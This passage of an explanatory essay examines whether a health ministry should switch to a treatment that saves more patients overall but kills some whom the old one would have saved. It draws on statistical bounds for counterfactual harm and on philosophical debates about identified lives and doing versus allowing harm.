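# Identified and statistical lives in choosing a treatment: when a policy that saves more lives may be rejected

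## The choice between two treatments that kill different people

Hospitals and health ministries often replace one treatment with another because fewer patients die on the new one. But a new drug that saves many patients the old drug could not help may also kill a few whom the old drug would have cured. Should a decision-maker accept such a change, and does it matter whether anyone can identify those few in advance? Philosophers, economists, lawyers and statisticians have all studied versions of this problem.

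A *switch* replaces the treatment in use with another for a whole group of patients. The patients *harmed by the switch* are those who would live under the old treatment but die under the new one. The patients *saved by the switch* are those who would die under the old treatment but live under the new one. An *identified person* is someone the decision-maker can single out, before acting, as the one who will suffer or benefit. A *statistical life* is a death or rescue that the decision-maker foresees only as part of a total, when nobody can say whose it will be.

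### Two antidotes

In *Russian roulette*, the Columbia University statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine a snakebite that kills anyone who goes without treatment. The antidote in use works perfectly except in the one-sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition. A proposed replacement works perfectly except in the one-seventh who have a different genetic condition. The two conditions occur independently. The doctors must give every patient the same antidote.

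Suppose that snakes bite 4,200 people, and that the two conditions occur among them in exactly these proportions. Then 700 die with the old antidote and 600 with the new one. Of the 700 who die with the old antidote, one-seventh, or 100, also have the other condition and would die with either antidote. The new antidote would save the other 600. Of the 3,500 who survive with the old antidote, one-seventh, or 500, have the condition that makes the new one fail, and would die if given it instead.

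| | Live under the new antidote | Die under the new antidote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Live under the old antidote** | 3,000 | 500 (harmed by the switch) | 3,500 |
| **Die under the old antidote** | 600 (saved by the switch) | 100 | 700 |
| **Total** | 3,600 | 600 | 4,200 |

So the switch prevents 100 deaths on balance, but it changes whether 1,100 people live or die. The totals would be the same if the new antidote saved 100 of the original 700 and harmed no one else, and in that case nobody would have grounds for complaint. The difficulty lies entirely in the 500 people who would die because of the switch.

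It also matters that everyone must get the same antidote. If the doctors could test each patient and keep both antidotes in stock, they would choose the right one for each patient, and only the 100 with both conditions would die. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, call a rule that gives a new drug only to the patients it benefits an "oracle policy", because following it requires knowledge that doctors normally lack.

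The missing knowledge concerns what statisticians call *potential outcomes*. A patient's potential outcome under a treatment is what would happen if the patient received it. Each snakebite patient has two potential outcomes, one for each antidote, and the four groups in the table are the four possible pairs. We can observe only one outcome in each pair, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a patient takes the new antidote and dies, we can only infer what the old one would have done. The snakebite example avoids this problem by assuming a genetic test that would reveal both outcomes, but real treatments seldom have such a test.

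### The same odds from a gun

Gelman and Mikhaeil compare the antidotes with a choice between two games of Russian roulette. In Mikhaeil's later blog post, *The Application Matters*, the player has a six-chamber gun with one loaded chamber and is offered a seven-chamber one instead, also with one loaded chamber. Switching lowers the chance of death from one in six to one in seven. If 4,200 people played, about 700 would die with the first gun and about 600 with the second, give or take a couple of dozen.

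The death rates match those of the antidotes, but nothing about a player determines whether the gun fires. A patient with the wrong gene would die on the old antidote every time, whereas a player who spins the cylinder again may get a different result. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe the antidote case as variation between people and the gun case as uncertainty within each person. One can still draw the table for the guns by imagining that both cylinders have already stopped turning. The proportions are the same, and 5 players in 42 would survive the old gun and die by the new one. But the table then treats the result of a spin as a trait of the player, which Gelman and Mikhaeil consider the wrong model of the game.

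Nearly everyone would take the seven-chamber gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil use that judgment against a proposed scoring rule for "first, do no harm", which counts causing a death as twice as bad as preventing one is good. Under that rule, the player should keep the six-chamber gun. Koch and colleagues agree about the guns but deny that the same reasoning applies to other decisions. They use the same fractions in an example where a judge must either release an arrested person before trial or impose cash bail, which may mean jail. Under bail, 86% of arrestees would avoid a new arrest, compared with 83% under release. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of the group and causes one for 12%. They argue that a judge might still choose release, giving more weight to the harm of state coercion than to its preventive benefits.

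The bail case is less like the antidote case than the similar numbers make it seem. Bail burdens everyone who must pay it or sit in jail, including people whose later conduct it does not change, so a judge could prefer release without giving extra weight to the arrests that bail causes. Koch and colleagues observe that an ordinary scoring rule would also pick the six-chamber option if the alternative cost enough, but the new antidote has no such cost. Gelman (2026), in a blog post, still sees no appeal in scoring decisions by what would have happened otherwise. Mikhaeil concedes more, granting that an intuition about guns has limited force, and turns to medical ethics for a better test.

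### When to keep the treatment that leaves more people dead

Gelman and Mikhaeil ask when it could make sense to keep the treatment under which more people die, if the only outcomes are survival and death. In the snakebite example, they are asking when a health ministry could rightly keep the old antidote and accept 700 deaths instead of 600.

They draw on the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to turn a runaway vehicle away from several people and towards one, and find that the answer often depends on agency. They suggest that one reason to keep the old treatment is that replacing it would be a kind of "social engineering" that reduces people's control over their own lives. This reason does not apply in the roulette case, because a change of guns "does not harm any identifiable patient".

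This argument is only a couple of sentences long, and it combines two separable ideas, one about control and the other about whether anyone can point to the victims. The snakebite patients already had little control, since the doctors were choosing one antidote for all of them. And it is not obvious why a loss of control should depend on whether the person who suffers it has a recognisable gene.

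"Identifiable" also covers more than one situation. If the hospital has tested everyone, the doctors can name each of the 500 patients whom the switch would harm. If nobody has run the test, the same 500 patients have the same genes, but nobody knows which patients they are. With the guns, no test could show in advance who would die. Gelman and Mikhaeil clearly mean to distinguish the antidotes from the guns, but they also say that their snakebite case is equivalent to treating a single patient whose genes are unknown. That patient faces a one-in-six risk on one antidote and a one-in-seven risk on the other, as the player does with the guns.

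Another of their examples suggests that a list of names is not what matters most to them either. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six, and can act so that it loses those with numbers divisible by seven instead. Although the company could list everyone affected by name, Gelman and Mikhaeil say that it could make sense to treat this case like roulette, because divisibility by six or seven has nothing to do with any relevant difference between customers. On this view, the doctors' list of 500 patients would matter only if the patients on it differed from the rest in a relevant way. The example does not settle whether a gene whose one known effect is to defeat an antidote is such a difference.

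### Before and after the outcome is known

Switching from one treatment to the other can look like a gain for everyone when judged *ex ante*, by people's chances before anyone knows the outcome, but like a catastrophe for some when judged *ex post*, by what happens to each person.

In the untested hospital, the switch cuts each patient's ex ante risk of death from about 16.7% to about 14.3%, so all 4,200 patients have reason to want it. Ex post, 600 people are alive who would have died without the switch, and 500 are dead who would have lived. Every player in the gun example also gains ex ante.

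Testing does not change the number of deaths under each antidote, but it changes the ex ante judgment, because chances depend on what people know. Once the results are in, 500 patients learn that the switch would take them from certain survival to certain death, and they will not see a 2.4-point improvement in the average as a benefit to them.

### Where "statistical life" comes from

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical life in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens by quoting a passage in which Schelling imagines a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. He predicts that the post office "will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". But if people hear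 that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and preventable deaths will rise by a barely noticeable amount, he predicts that few "will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

Schelling's main aim was to find a way to value public spending on safety, though people usually remember his example of the girl. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces that problem to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 RAND analysts finished a plan for a bombing strike on the Soviet Union that gave no weight to the lives of aircrews. Their calculations favoured sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists spent years working on how to weigh lives against dollars. Schelling, who later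 worked at RAND, supervised a 1963 dissertation on the value of saving lives by Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot.

Schelling avoided putting a value on any known person's life and instead asked what people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. Banzhaf illustrates the idea with a city of one million people where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, so the city can expect two fewer early deaths. If each resident would pay $10 for this, the value of a statistical life is $10 times 500,000, or $5 million. American agencies adopted such figures. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency used $5.8 million and the Department of Transportation used $2.5 million.

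Heinzerling, a law professor, also points out that the phrase "statistical life" has two meanings. It can mean the life of a real person who will probably die, though nobody can say who that is. It can also mean only a sum of small risks spread over many people, and not anyone's life. The untested snakebite patients fit the first meaning well, because there are 500 of them and each has a particular gene. The roulette players fit the second better, at least until someone pulls a trigger. Calling the victims "statistical" in both cases makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one case to the other without noticing.

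### Whom to rescue and whom one may harm

The cases of Schelling's girl and Jessica McClure both raise a question about rescue. McClure, an eighteen-month-old, spent 58 hours stuck in a well in 1987, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein remark that similar resources, spent on preventive care for children, could save hundreds of lives. The issue in both cases is whether a known person in danger has a stronger claim to help than an unknown one, and nobody proposes to injure anyone.

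Heinzerling writes about harm, such as the deaths that factories and vehicles cause. Nobody can name the victims beforehand, and regulators may let the deaths continue if preventing them would cost more than the official value of the lives. Nobody reasons this way about a known victim. Killing a particular person would be murder even if the death were worth $10 million to somebody and the official value of a life were lower. She concludes that people lose a basic protection against harm by others once officials describe them in statistical terms.

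Discussions of identified and statistical lives cover both a question about helping people and a question about harming them, and the two are easy to confuse. Introducing their collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) observe that people are more inclined to "assist (and avoid harming)" those whom they can identify as being at high risk. But an answer to the question about helping does not settle the one about harming. Someone may think it proper to spend a rescue budget on strangers nobody can name, and still think it wrong to kill a stranger on the grounds that nobody can name them.

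A switch raises both questions, since it saves some patients and harms others, and a preference for identified people can favor either choice. Suppose the hospital can test only for the condition that defeats the old antidote. The doctors can then name the 700 people who will die if the hospital does not switch, but none of the 500 whom the switch would harm. Anyone who gives priority to identified people will be inclined to switch. If the hospital can test only for the condition that defeats the new antidote, the doctors can name the 600 people who would die under it, and the same priority becomes a reason to keep the old one.

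## Estimating how many patients a switch would harm

A health ministry would usually have only a clinical trial, not the snakebite doctors' genetic test. Suppose the trial is perfect, meaning that researchers assign patients to the two antidotes at random, every patient takes the assigned antidote, and enough people take part that chance has no noticeable effect on the results. One patient in six dies on the old antidote and one in seven on the new one.

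Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the antidote, so the ministry can apply both death rates to its next 4,200 patients and estimate that 700 would die with the old antidote and 600 with the new one. But each person in the trial took only one antidote, so the ministry does not learn how many of those 600 are among the 700.

### From death rates to limits

Arithmetic still rules out some answers. Of the 600 patients who would die with the new antidote, the switch harms some number H, and the other 600 − H would die with either antidote. Those 600 − H are also among the 700 who would die with the old antidote. The switch saves the rest of the 700, which is 700 − (600 − H), or 100 + H patients.

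H cannot be less than 0, and it cannot be more than 600 because everyone the switch harms dies with the new antidote. The trial is therefore compatible with the switch harming anywhere from 0 to 600 patients and saving 100 more than it harms.

| Harmed by the switch | Saved by the switch | Die with either | Live with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 600 | 3,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 100 | 3,000 |
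| 600 | 700 | 0 | 2,900 |

Statisticians call such limits bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these bounds are the tightest possible, so even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow them. The data give the exact number harmed only in unusual cases, such as when one treatment never fails. If nobody died with the old antidote, the switch would have caused every death with the new one.

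The figure of 500 patients harmed depends on Gelman and Mikhaeil's assumption that the two genetic conditions occur independently. Nothing in the trial supports that assumption. If both antidotes tended to fail in frail patients, the two sets of deaths would overlap more and the switch would harm fewer than 500. If the conditions were different variants of one gene, so that nobody could have both, it would harm 600. In Koch and colleagues' example, the figure of 12% of arrestees harmed by bail also depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from zero to 14%.

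Some statisticians try to learn more from a trial than the limits. The exact number of deaths in each arm is slightly more probable under some combinations of saved and harmed patients than under others, and in a small trial the difference can matter. *Counting Defiers* (2019), by the economist Amanda Kowalski, compares two invented trials of 100 people with the same net benefit. In one the drug would save 40 and kill nobody, and in the other it would save 70 and kill 30. In the second trial, but not the first, a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the drug kills nobody. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) shows that decision rules using these differences in probability can outperform a rule based on the limits alone in samples of 2 to 50 people. A ministry choosing for thousands of patients will usually have to rely on the limits.

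### Two definitions of harm

In a hospital that has tested nobody, whether the switch harms anyone also depends on the definition of harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast two definitions. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a patient ends up worse off than they would have been under the other treatment. *Interventionist harm* occurs when a patient gets the treatment with the worse expected result for patients with the same known features.

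Under the counterfactual definition, the switch harms between 0 and 600 people, and the ministry cannot determine the exact number. Under the interventionist definition, the switch harms nobody because it lowers every patient's known risk, while keeping the old antidote would harm all 4,200 patients. If the hospital then tests everyone, the definitions agree, because the known features now include the gene, and patients with the wrong one do worse on the new antidote under either definition.

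Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the interventionist definition is closer to what medical ethics already requires. They start from the view of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress that the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose risks of harm. Where outcomes are uncertain, a doctor breaches that duty by departing from a "standard of due care". Doctors accept that a second treatment meets this standard when trials show that it does no worse on average than the first. So a doctor can prescribe the second treatment with due care even if it kills some patients who would have lived on the first. If taking due care means doing no harm, then "harm" in the doctor's oath cannot mean counterfactual harm.

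That last condition is the weak point. A person may think that a careful doctor sometimes harms a patient without being at fault. For that person, the standard of due care determines whether to blame the doctor, but not whether the patient would have been better off.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example that favours the counterfactual definition. Half the people with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some patients, 10% of the total, who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first treatment. If so, doctors care about something besides survival rates. Survival in a trial would be 80% for both treatments, so doctors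 could act on that concern only if they knew how the treatments work.

### Using what doctors know about patients

Doctors can narrow the limits by grouping patients by something they can observe. Suppose 700 of the 4,200 snakebite patients arrive with breathing trouble, and the trial reports deaths separately for patients with and without it.

| | Patients | Die with old antidote | Die with new antidote | Harmed by the switch |
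|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breathing trouble** | 700 | 600 | 200 | 0 to 100 |
| **No breathing trouble** | 3,500 | 100 | 400 | 300 to 400 |
| **All** | 4,200 | 700 | 600 | 300 to 500 |

Among the 3,500 patients without breathing trouble, the new antidote leads to 300 more deaths than the old one, so the switch must kill at least 300 people who would have lived. Among the other 700, only 100 survive with the old antidote, so the switch cannot harm more than 100 of them. The range for the total number harmed narrows from 0–600 to 300–500, although the total deaths with each antidote have not changed. A hospital that could stock both antidotes would give the new one only to patients with breathing trouble, and 300 patients would die in all.

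Kallus developed a method for estimating such limits from many characteristics at once, and tried it on a French programme of career counselling for the unemployed. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, group patients in a similar way and apply their method to ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. The limits can also guide decisions. When the stakes are high, *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) advises against a treatment if even its best case involves substantial harm. It also sets out a stricter policy that keeps the worst case below a chosen level.

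In the breathing example, the lower limit rises above zero because one group of patients does worse on average with the new antidote. An interventionist would object to giving it to that group for the same reason. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) makes this point about Kallus's method, which in practice tests for harm by checking whether the average effect is negative.

### The drug that harms only men

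A second way to narrow the limits is to add records of patients who chose their own treatment. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, begin with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose a survey then finds no deaths among people who were free to choose whether to take the drug. A drug with no effect could not produce that result, because 10% would die whatever they chose. Some patients must therefore have avoided the drug when it would have killed them.

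The main example concerns a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, for both men and women. In a later survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

Of every 1,000 men in the survey, 700 choose the drug and 490 of them survive, while 300 avoid it and 210 of them survive. According to the trial, 490 of the 1,000 would survive if all of them took the drug. The men who choose it already account for those 490, so none of the 300 who avoid it would survive if they took it, and the drug would kill the 210 who survive without it. The trial also shows that 210 of the 1,000 would survive if none took the drug. The men who avoid it already account for those 210, so the 490 who choose it and survive would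 have died without it. Compared with giving the drug to no one, giving it to everyone would save 49% of men and kill 21%, an average gain of 28 percentage points.

Of 1,000 women, 700 choose the drug, and 189 of them survive. If all 1,000 took it, 489 would survive. The same subtraction, 489 minus 189, gives 300, so all 300 women who avoid the drug would survive if they took it. The drug harms none of the women and saves about 28% of them. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, while men face a serious risk that the trial alone did not reveal.

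Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that anyone could carry out this calculation in practice. It requires the people in the survey and the trial to be alike, including in how often they would choose the drug. Dawid and Senn point to TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs made up of two parts with almost identical designs. Patients in one part still differed in important ways from patients in the other before treatment began. The people in a trial and a survey would normally differ more than that.

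In their 2024 *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud accept the numbers for the sake of argument but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. They object that Mueller and Pearl use the survey only in the counterfactual analysis, when it also shows whether each patient wants the drug. Among men who do not want it, the death rate is 30% without the drug and 100% with it. Among men who want it, these rates are reversed. An interventionist who compares these death rates will give the drug only to the men who want it, and 70% of men will survive. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, whenever an analyst can properly combine the two kinds of data, the counterfactual and interventionist approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases.

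Their theorem covers only the detection of harm, so analysts can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a doctor has to treat a man without knowing whether he wanted the drug. Dawid and Senn would give it to him, because 49% of such men survive with it and 21% without it. A doctor who gave three times as much weight to deaths caused as to deaths prevented would withhold it. The theorem also helps little with the snakebite trial, where the lower limit is zero and neither analysis detects any harm, though the switch may still harm hundreds of people. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that this debate concerns harm to one individual, whereas health policy usually deals with groups, for which the number harmed may matter as well as whether there is any harm.

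### Whether each patient's outcome is fixed

The calculations so far assume that both of a patient's potential outcomes are settled in advance. Pearl defends this assumption by treating chance as ignorance, so that researchers who knew enough about a patient's body, history and circumstances could predict the outcome exactly. Dawid and Senn reply that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future, and that even then it is hard to allow for events after the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody has direct evidence that patients' outcomes are fixed in this way.

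For some outcomes, though not death, researchers can check whether a treatment's effect varies between people by treating each person repeatedly. Dawid and Senn describe an experiment in which volunteers took each of two versions of a drug twice, while researchers measured how much of it reached the blood. They found no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from one volunteer to another in a stable way. The average over all the volunteers was a better guide to any one of them than that person's own measurements.

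The effects of many treatments probably depend on both fixed traits and chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a headache drug that never works on migraines and works on other headaches with some probability. A migraine patient's result is fixed, while another patient's may differ from one headache to the next.

Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. If a model includes every cause of an outcome and some chance remains, what would have happened under one treatment is independent of what did happen under the other. Beckers finds the same idea in earlier work by several authors, including Dawid. This gives a definite answer for the two guns, the same 5 players in 42 as before.

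The answer is less definite for patients, because they may differ in ways nobody has noticed. Suppose half of the 4,200 patients would survive with either antidote, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of dying with the old one and a two-in-seven chance with the new one. The death rates in the trial would still be one in six with the old antidote and one in seven with the new one, but the switch would now harm about 2,100 × 2/3 × 2/7 = 400 patients. So even if chance plays a large part in every death, the ministry cannot assume that the figure is 500.

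### Two mistakes about averages

A treatment that helps patients on average can still harm some of them, though people often assume that it harms nobody. In an example from Kallus, half of users click a button in the old version of a website, and half click it in the new version. The change may affect no one, or it may make half of the users start clicking and the other half stop. A popular statistic in medicine, the "number needed to treat", can lead to the same mistake. Doctors calculate it by dividing one by the difference between two rates, and Mueller and Pearl point out that this is correct only if the treatment harms no one. For the antidotes the calculation gives 42, which a reader could easily take to mean that the switch saves one patient in 42 and does nothing to the others. In fact, the switch may save as many as one patient in six and kill almost as many.

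The other mistake is to treat a group's average as knowledge about one patient. Mueller and Pearl say that a man has a 21% chance of dying because of the drug. By their own figures, the drug would kill 70% of the men who do not want it and none of the men who do, so 21% is not the risk for any man whose wishes are known. Dividing the men by age as well might give different figures again. Dawid and Senn are right that a doctor who knows only a patient's sex has nothing better to go on than the average for that sex. The doctor should still present the 21% to the patient as the share of men whom the drug would kill, since his own risk may be much higher or zero.

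## Killing patients or failing to save them

In Gelman and Mikhaeil's snakebite example, neither antidote hurts anyone. Each does nothing for patients with the wrong gene, and the venom kills them. Suppose instead that the new antidote poisons the patients who have the wrong gene for it. As before, 600 patients die instead of 700, and 500 of the 600 would have lived with the old antidote. But a doctor who injects a poison seems to kill the patient, not just fail to save them.

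Philosophers distinguish *doing harm*, or bringing it about, from *allowing harm*, or failing to prevent it. Many think doing harm is harder to justify. Some accept a *constraint*, a moral rule against harming someone even to prevent more harm to others. Anyone who accepts such a rule needs to know whether switching harms the 500 or allows them to be harmed. Philosophers have mostly tested their answers on imaginary cases involving trams and trolleys, because they can change one detail and keep the rest the same.

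### The driver, the surgeon and the passer-by

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track onto another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot thought the driver should obviously steer towards the one. She also thought doctors with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it. Yet most people would be appalled if the doctors killed someone to make a serum from the body, even to save several lives.

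Foot explained these judgments by separating negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody on either track and should injure as few people as possible. The doctors with the scarce drug are choosing whom to help, so they should help more people. To make the serum, doctors would have to injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter.

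She was arguing against the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even when it would be wrong to intend it. In her counterexample, a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. The doctors would neither aim at his death nor benefit from it, yet making the gas still seems wrong. This matters for the antidotes because the ministry does not aim at anyone's death or gain by it, whether the new drug is useless or poisonous. If intention decided the matter, neither drug would be morally worse than the other.

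The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976. Her version contrasts the driver with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man and transplanting his organs. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) tests Foot's explanation with another case, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can turn the trolley by throwing a lever. A passer-by who does nothing fails to save five people but does not kill them, whereas throwing the lever kills one. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the lever alone, but Thomson believed that he was permitted to throw it.

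She also believed that he should not push a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. She explained that the person at the lever takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead, by a method that does not in itself violate that person's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he survives the fall. The surgeon fails a different part of the test, because organ failure threatens the five patients and he does not transfer it to the young man. Thomson also applied the idea to a hospital where fumes from a building next door are drifting towards a room of five patients. We may divert the fumes into a room with one patient, but we may not release fresh fumes as a by-product of propping up a ceiling that is about to fall on the five. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should make an exception only for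 moving a threat.

In 2008 Thomson decided that the passer-by may not turn the trolley after all. Kamm's *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013) sets out Thomson's reasoning. If the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto himself but refused, it would be wrong for him to turn it onto a stranger. Nobody has to give up his own life for the five, so he may let them die. Thomson argued that even if he has no way to sacrifice himself, he may not impose on a stranger a sacrifice that he would not make himself and that the stranger has not agreed to. The driver differs because he will kill five people if he does not turn.

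The philosopher Frances Kamm is not persuaded. She points out that we often impose burdens on others that we would not volunteer to bear, as when a government drafts soldiers. She also thinks that a passer-by may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and hit someone else. And she argues that being the driver settles less than Thomson supposed, because a driver heading for five people is not permitted to stop the trolley by toppling a man in front of it, or with a bomb whose fragments will kill a bystander. If so, how someone kills matters, as well as whether that person would otherwise have killed more people.

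### Why doing harm might be worse

Foot's rule needs an account of the difference between injuring someone and merely failing to help. Her later essays base the difference on a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, explains that on Foot's view people do harm if they start such a sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they decline to interrupt a sequence or if they remove something that was holding it back. Woollard thinks this account is the most promising one but unfinished. Almost any harm a person allows depends in some way on that person's behaviour, since it would not have happened if the person had stepped in, and Foot did not explain what makes a sequence independent enough to count as someone else's or nobody's.

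Warren Quinn, another American philosopher, held that a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if it is an inaction. Woollard illustrates this with a rescue worker who is driving two injured men to hospital and sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving on is an action, but it contributes to the third man's death only by explaining why the worker did not stop for him, so the worker allows the death. Pushing the boulder towards him to clear the road would contribute directly, so the worker would be doing harm.

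Injecting a useless antidote is like driving on. It is why the patient did not get the drug that would have worked, but the venom would have had the same effect without the injection. Injecting poison is like pushing the boulder. Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to people's say over their own bodies, which bears on whether a switch takes control away from patients. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that Quinn never explains what makes a piece of behaviour an action. For example, we could describe pushing the boulder as failing to leave it where it was.

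Kamm traces how the harm and the benefit are connected. When the trolley turns, its movement away from the five both saves them and kills the one. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm allows harm that results from the greater good itself, or from something closely connected to it. It forbids using a separate device that produces the good and also kills somebody directly, as the bomb does. The principle is more lenient about indirect harm. Suppose the gas in Foot's hospital is harmless, but spraying it shifts the air currents and carries deadly germs to another patient. Kamm thinks the doctors may use it even if they know this will happen.

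A drug can harm people in the same way. An antidote might be harmless in itself but weaken some patients' defences, so that an infection they already carry kills them. Under Kamm's principle, by analogy with the gas, these deaths would be easier to justify than deaths from poison. It is hard to see why the patients should agree, since the infection is just as fatal to them and the ministry foresees the deaths just as clearly. Kamm calls her statement of the principle rough and expects that further cases will require changes to it.

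Woollard herself defends the distinction in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) on the ground that it protects people from imposition. My body and property would hardly be mine if others were allowed to harm me through them whenever that helped enough people, or if I always had to use them for whoever needed them most. She therefore defends both a constraint against doing harm and a limited permission to allow it. Her account explains well why injecting someone with poison is especially serious. But it requires a view about what belongs to whom, which is much less obvious for a hospital's stock of medicine than for a patient's body.

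Some philosophers, such as Rachels in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), hold that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, compares two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. But this shows only that letting someone die can be as bad as killing. Foot accepted that, and thought a man could murder his child by starvation as well as by poison. The distinction between killing and letting die could still matter where nobody wants anyone dead, as in the choice of an antidote.

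In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan raises a doubt that is harder to answer. If someone refuses to kill one person to save two, one more person dies than if he had acted. McMahan finds it difficult to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than that whole extra life. In the snakebite case, the ministry would have to believe that how it acts matters more than 100 lives.

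### Useless antidotes and poisonous ones

The old antidote could also be useless or poisonous to the patients it does not save, so there are four possible choices. Each box shows the deaths if the ministry keeps the old antidote, followed by the deaths if it switches.

| | New antidote is useless to some | New antidote poisons some |
|---|---|---|
| **Old antidote is useless to some** | 700 let die, or 600 let die | 700 let die, or 600 killed |
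| **Old antidote poisons some** | 700 killed, or 600 let die | 700 killed, or 600 killed |

If each antidote simply fails to work in some patients, as in the original example, the ministry is in the same position as Foot's doctors with the scarce drug. The new antidote would save 600 people whom the old one cannot, and the old one would save 500 whom the new one cannot. A constraint against doing harm gives no reason to keep the old antidote. Thomson's 1985 account leads to the same answer, because the venom already threatens all 4,200 patients and switching only reduces the number who die from it.

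Not everyone agrees that the ministry must then rescue the larger group. In a short reply to Foot, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that if doctors gave all of a scarce drug to one patient instead of five others, none of the five could say that the doctors owed it to him. They could complain if the drug had been wasted, but it was not. Anscombe accepts that the greater number is a perfectly good reason to help the five, but denies that it is wrong to act on some other reason. On her view, a ministry that kept the old antidote would not wrong the 600 patients whom the new one would save. Switching would not wrong the 500 either, so her argument gives them no special protection.

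If the old antidote does nothing for some patients and the new one poisons some, the switch looks more like making the gas in Foot's hospital. The ministry would be saving people from the venom with something that kills others, and the poison is a new threat rather than the old one redirected. Here the constraint does count against the switch. But the comparison with the gas is unfair to the ministry in two ways.

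The patient in the next room would have been safe from the fumes if the doctors had done nothing, whereas a snakebite patient will die without treatment. The poison therefore leaves the patients it kills little worse off than no treatment would have, because the venom would have killed them anyway. And 100 of the 600 would have died with the old antidote too. Foot discusses a similar case, in which explorers in a flooding cave can escape only by dynamiting a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. She thinks it reasonable to use the dynamite if he is going to drown with the rest of them. So the objection to the poisonous antidote rests on the fact that the other 500 could have had the old one.

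The gas also harms one patient as a by-product of treating others, whereas each injection of antidote is meant to save the person who receives it. An injection that poisons a patient doesn't help anyone else. The 500 deaths result from giving everyone the same drug, but as long as nobody knows who has which gene, a doctor can honestly offer it to each patient as that patient's best chance. Giving the drug still kills the 500, but it is less like using one person for the sake of others.

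A drug is harder to defend if it kills people who would have recovered without treatment, as the second treatment in Richens and colleagues' example does. Such a drug harms those people, whatever we compare it with.

If the old antidote poisons people and the new one is only useless to some, the constraint favours the switch, because the ministry would kill nobody in future and lose fewer patients. If both are poisonous, the ministry is like Foot's driver and should choose the antidote that kills fewer. Kamm's warning that a driver may not use every possible method matters little here, since both antidotes are injected. Thomson's surgeon example does suggest a limit. The surgeon caused his five patients' organ failure by carelessly giving them the wrong chemical, yet Thomson still denies that he may cut up the young man to save them. By the same reasoning, having poisoned some patients with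 the old drug does not permit a ministry to kill others to rescue them. But a switch affects only future deaths, as the driver's choice does.

### When the old treatment is already in use

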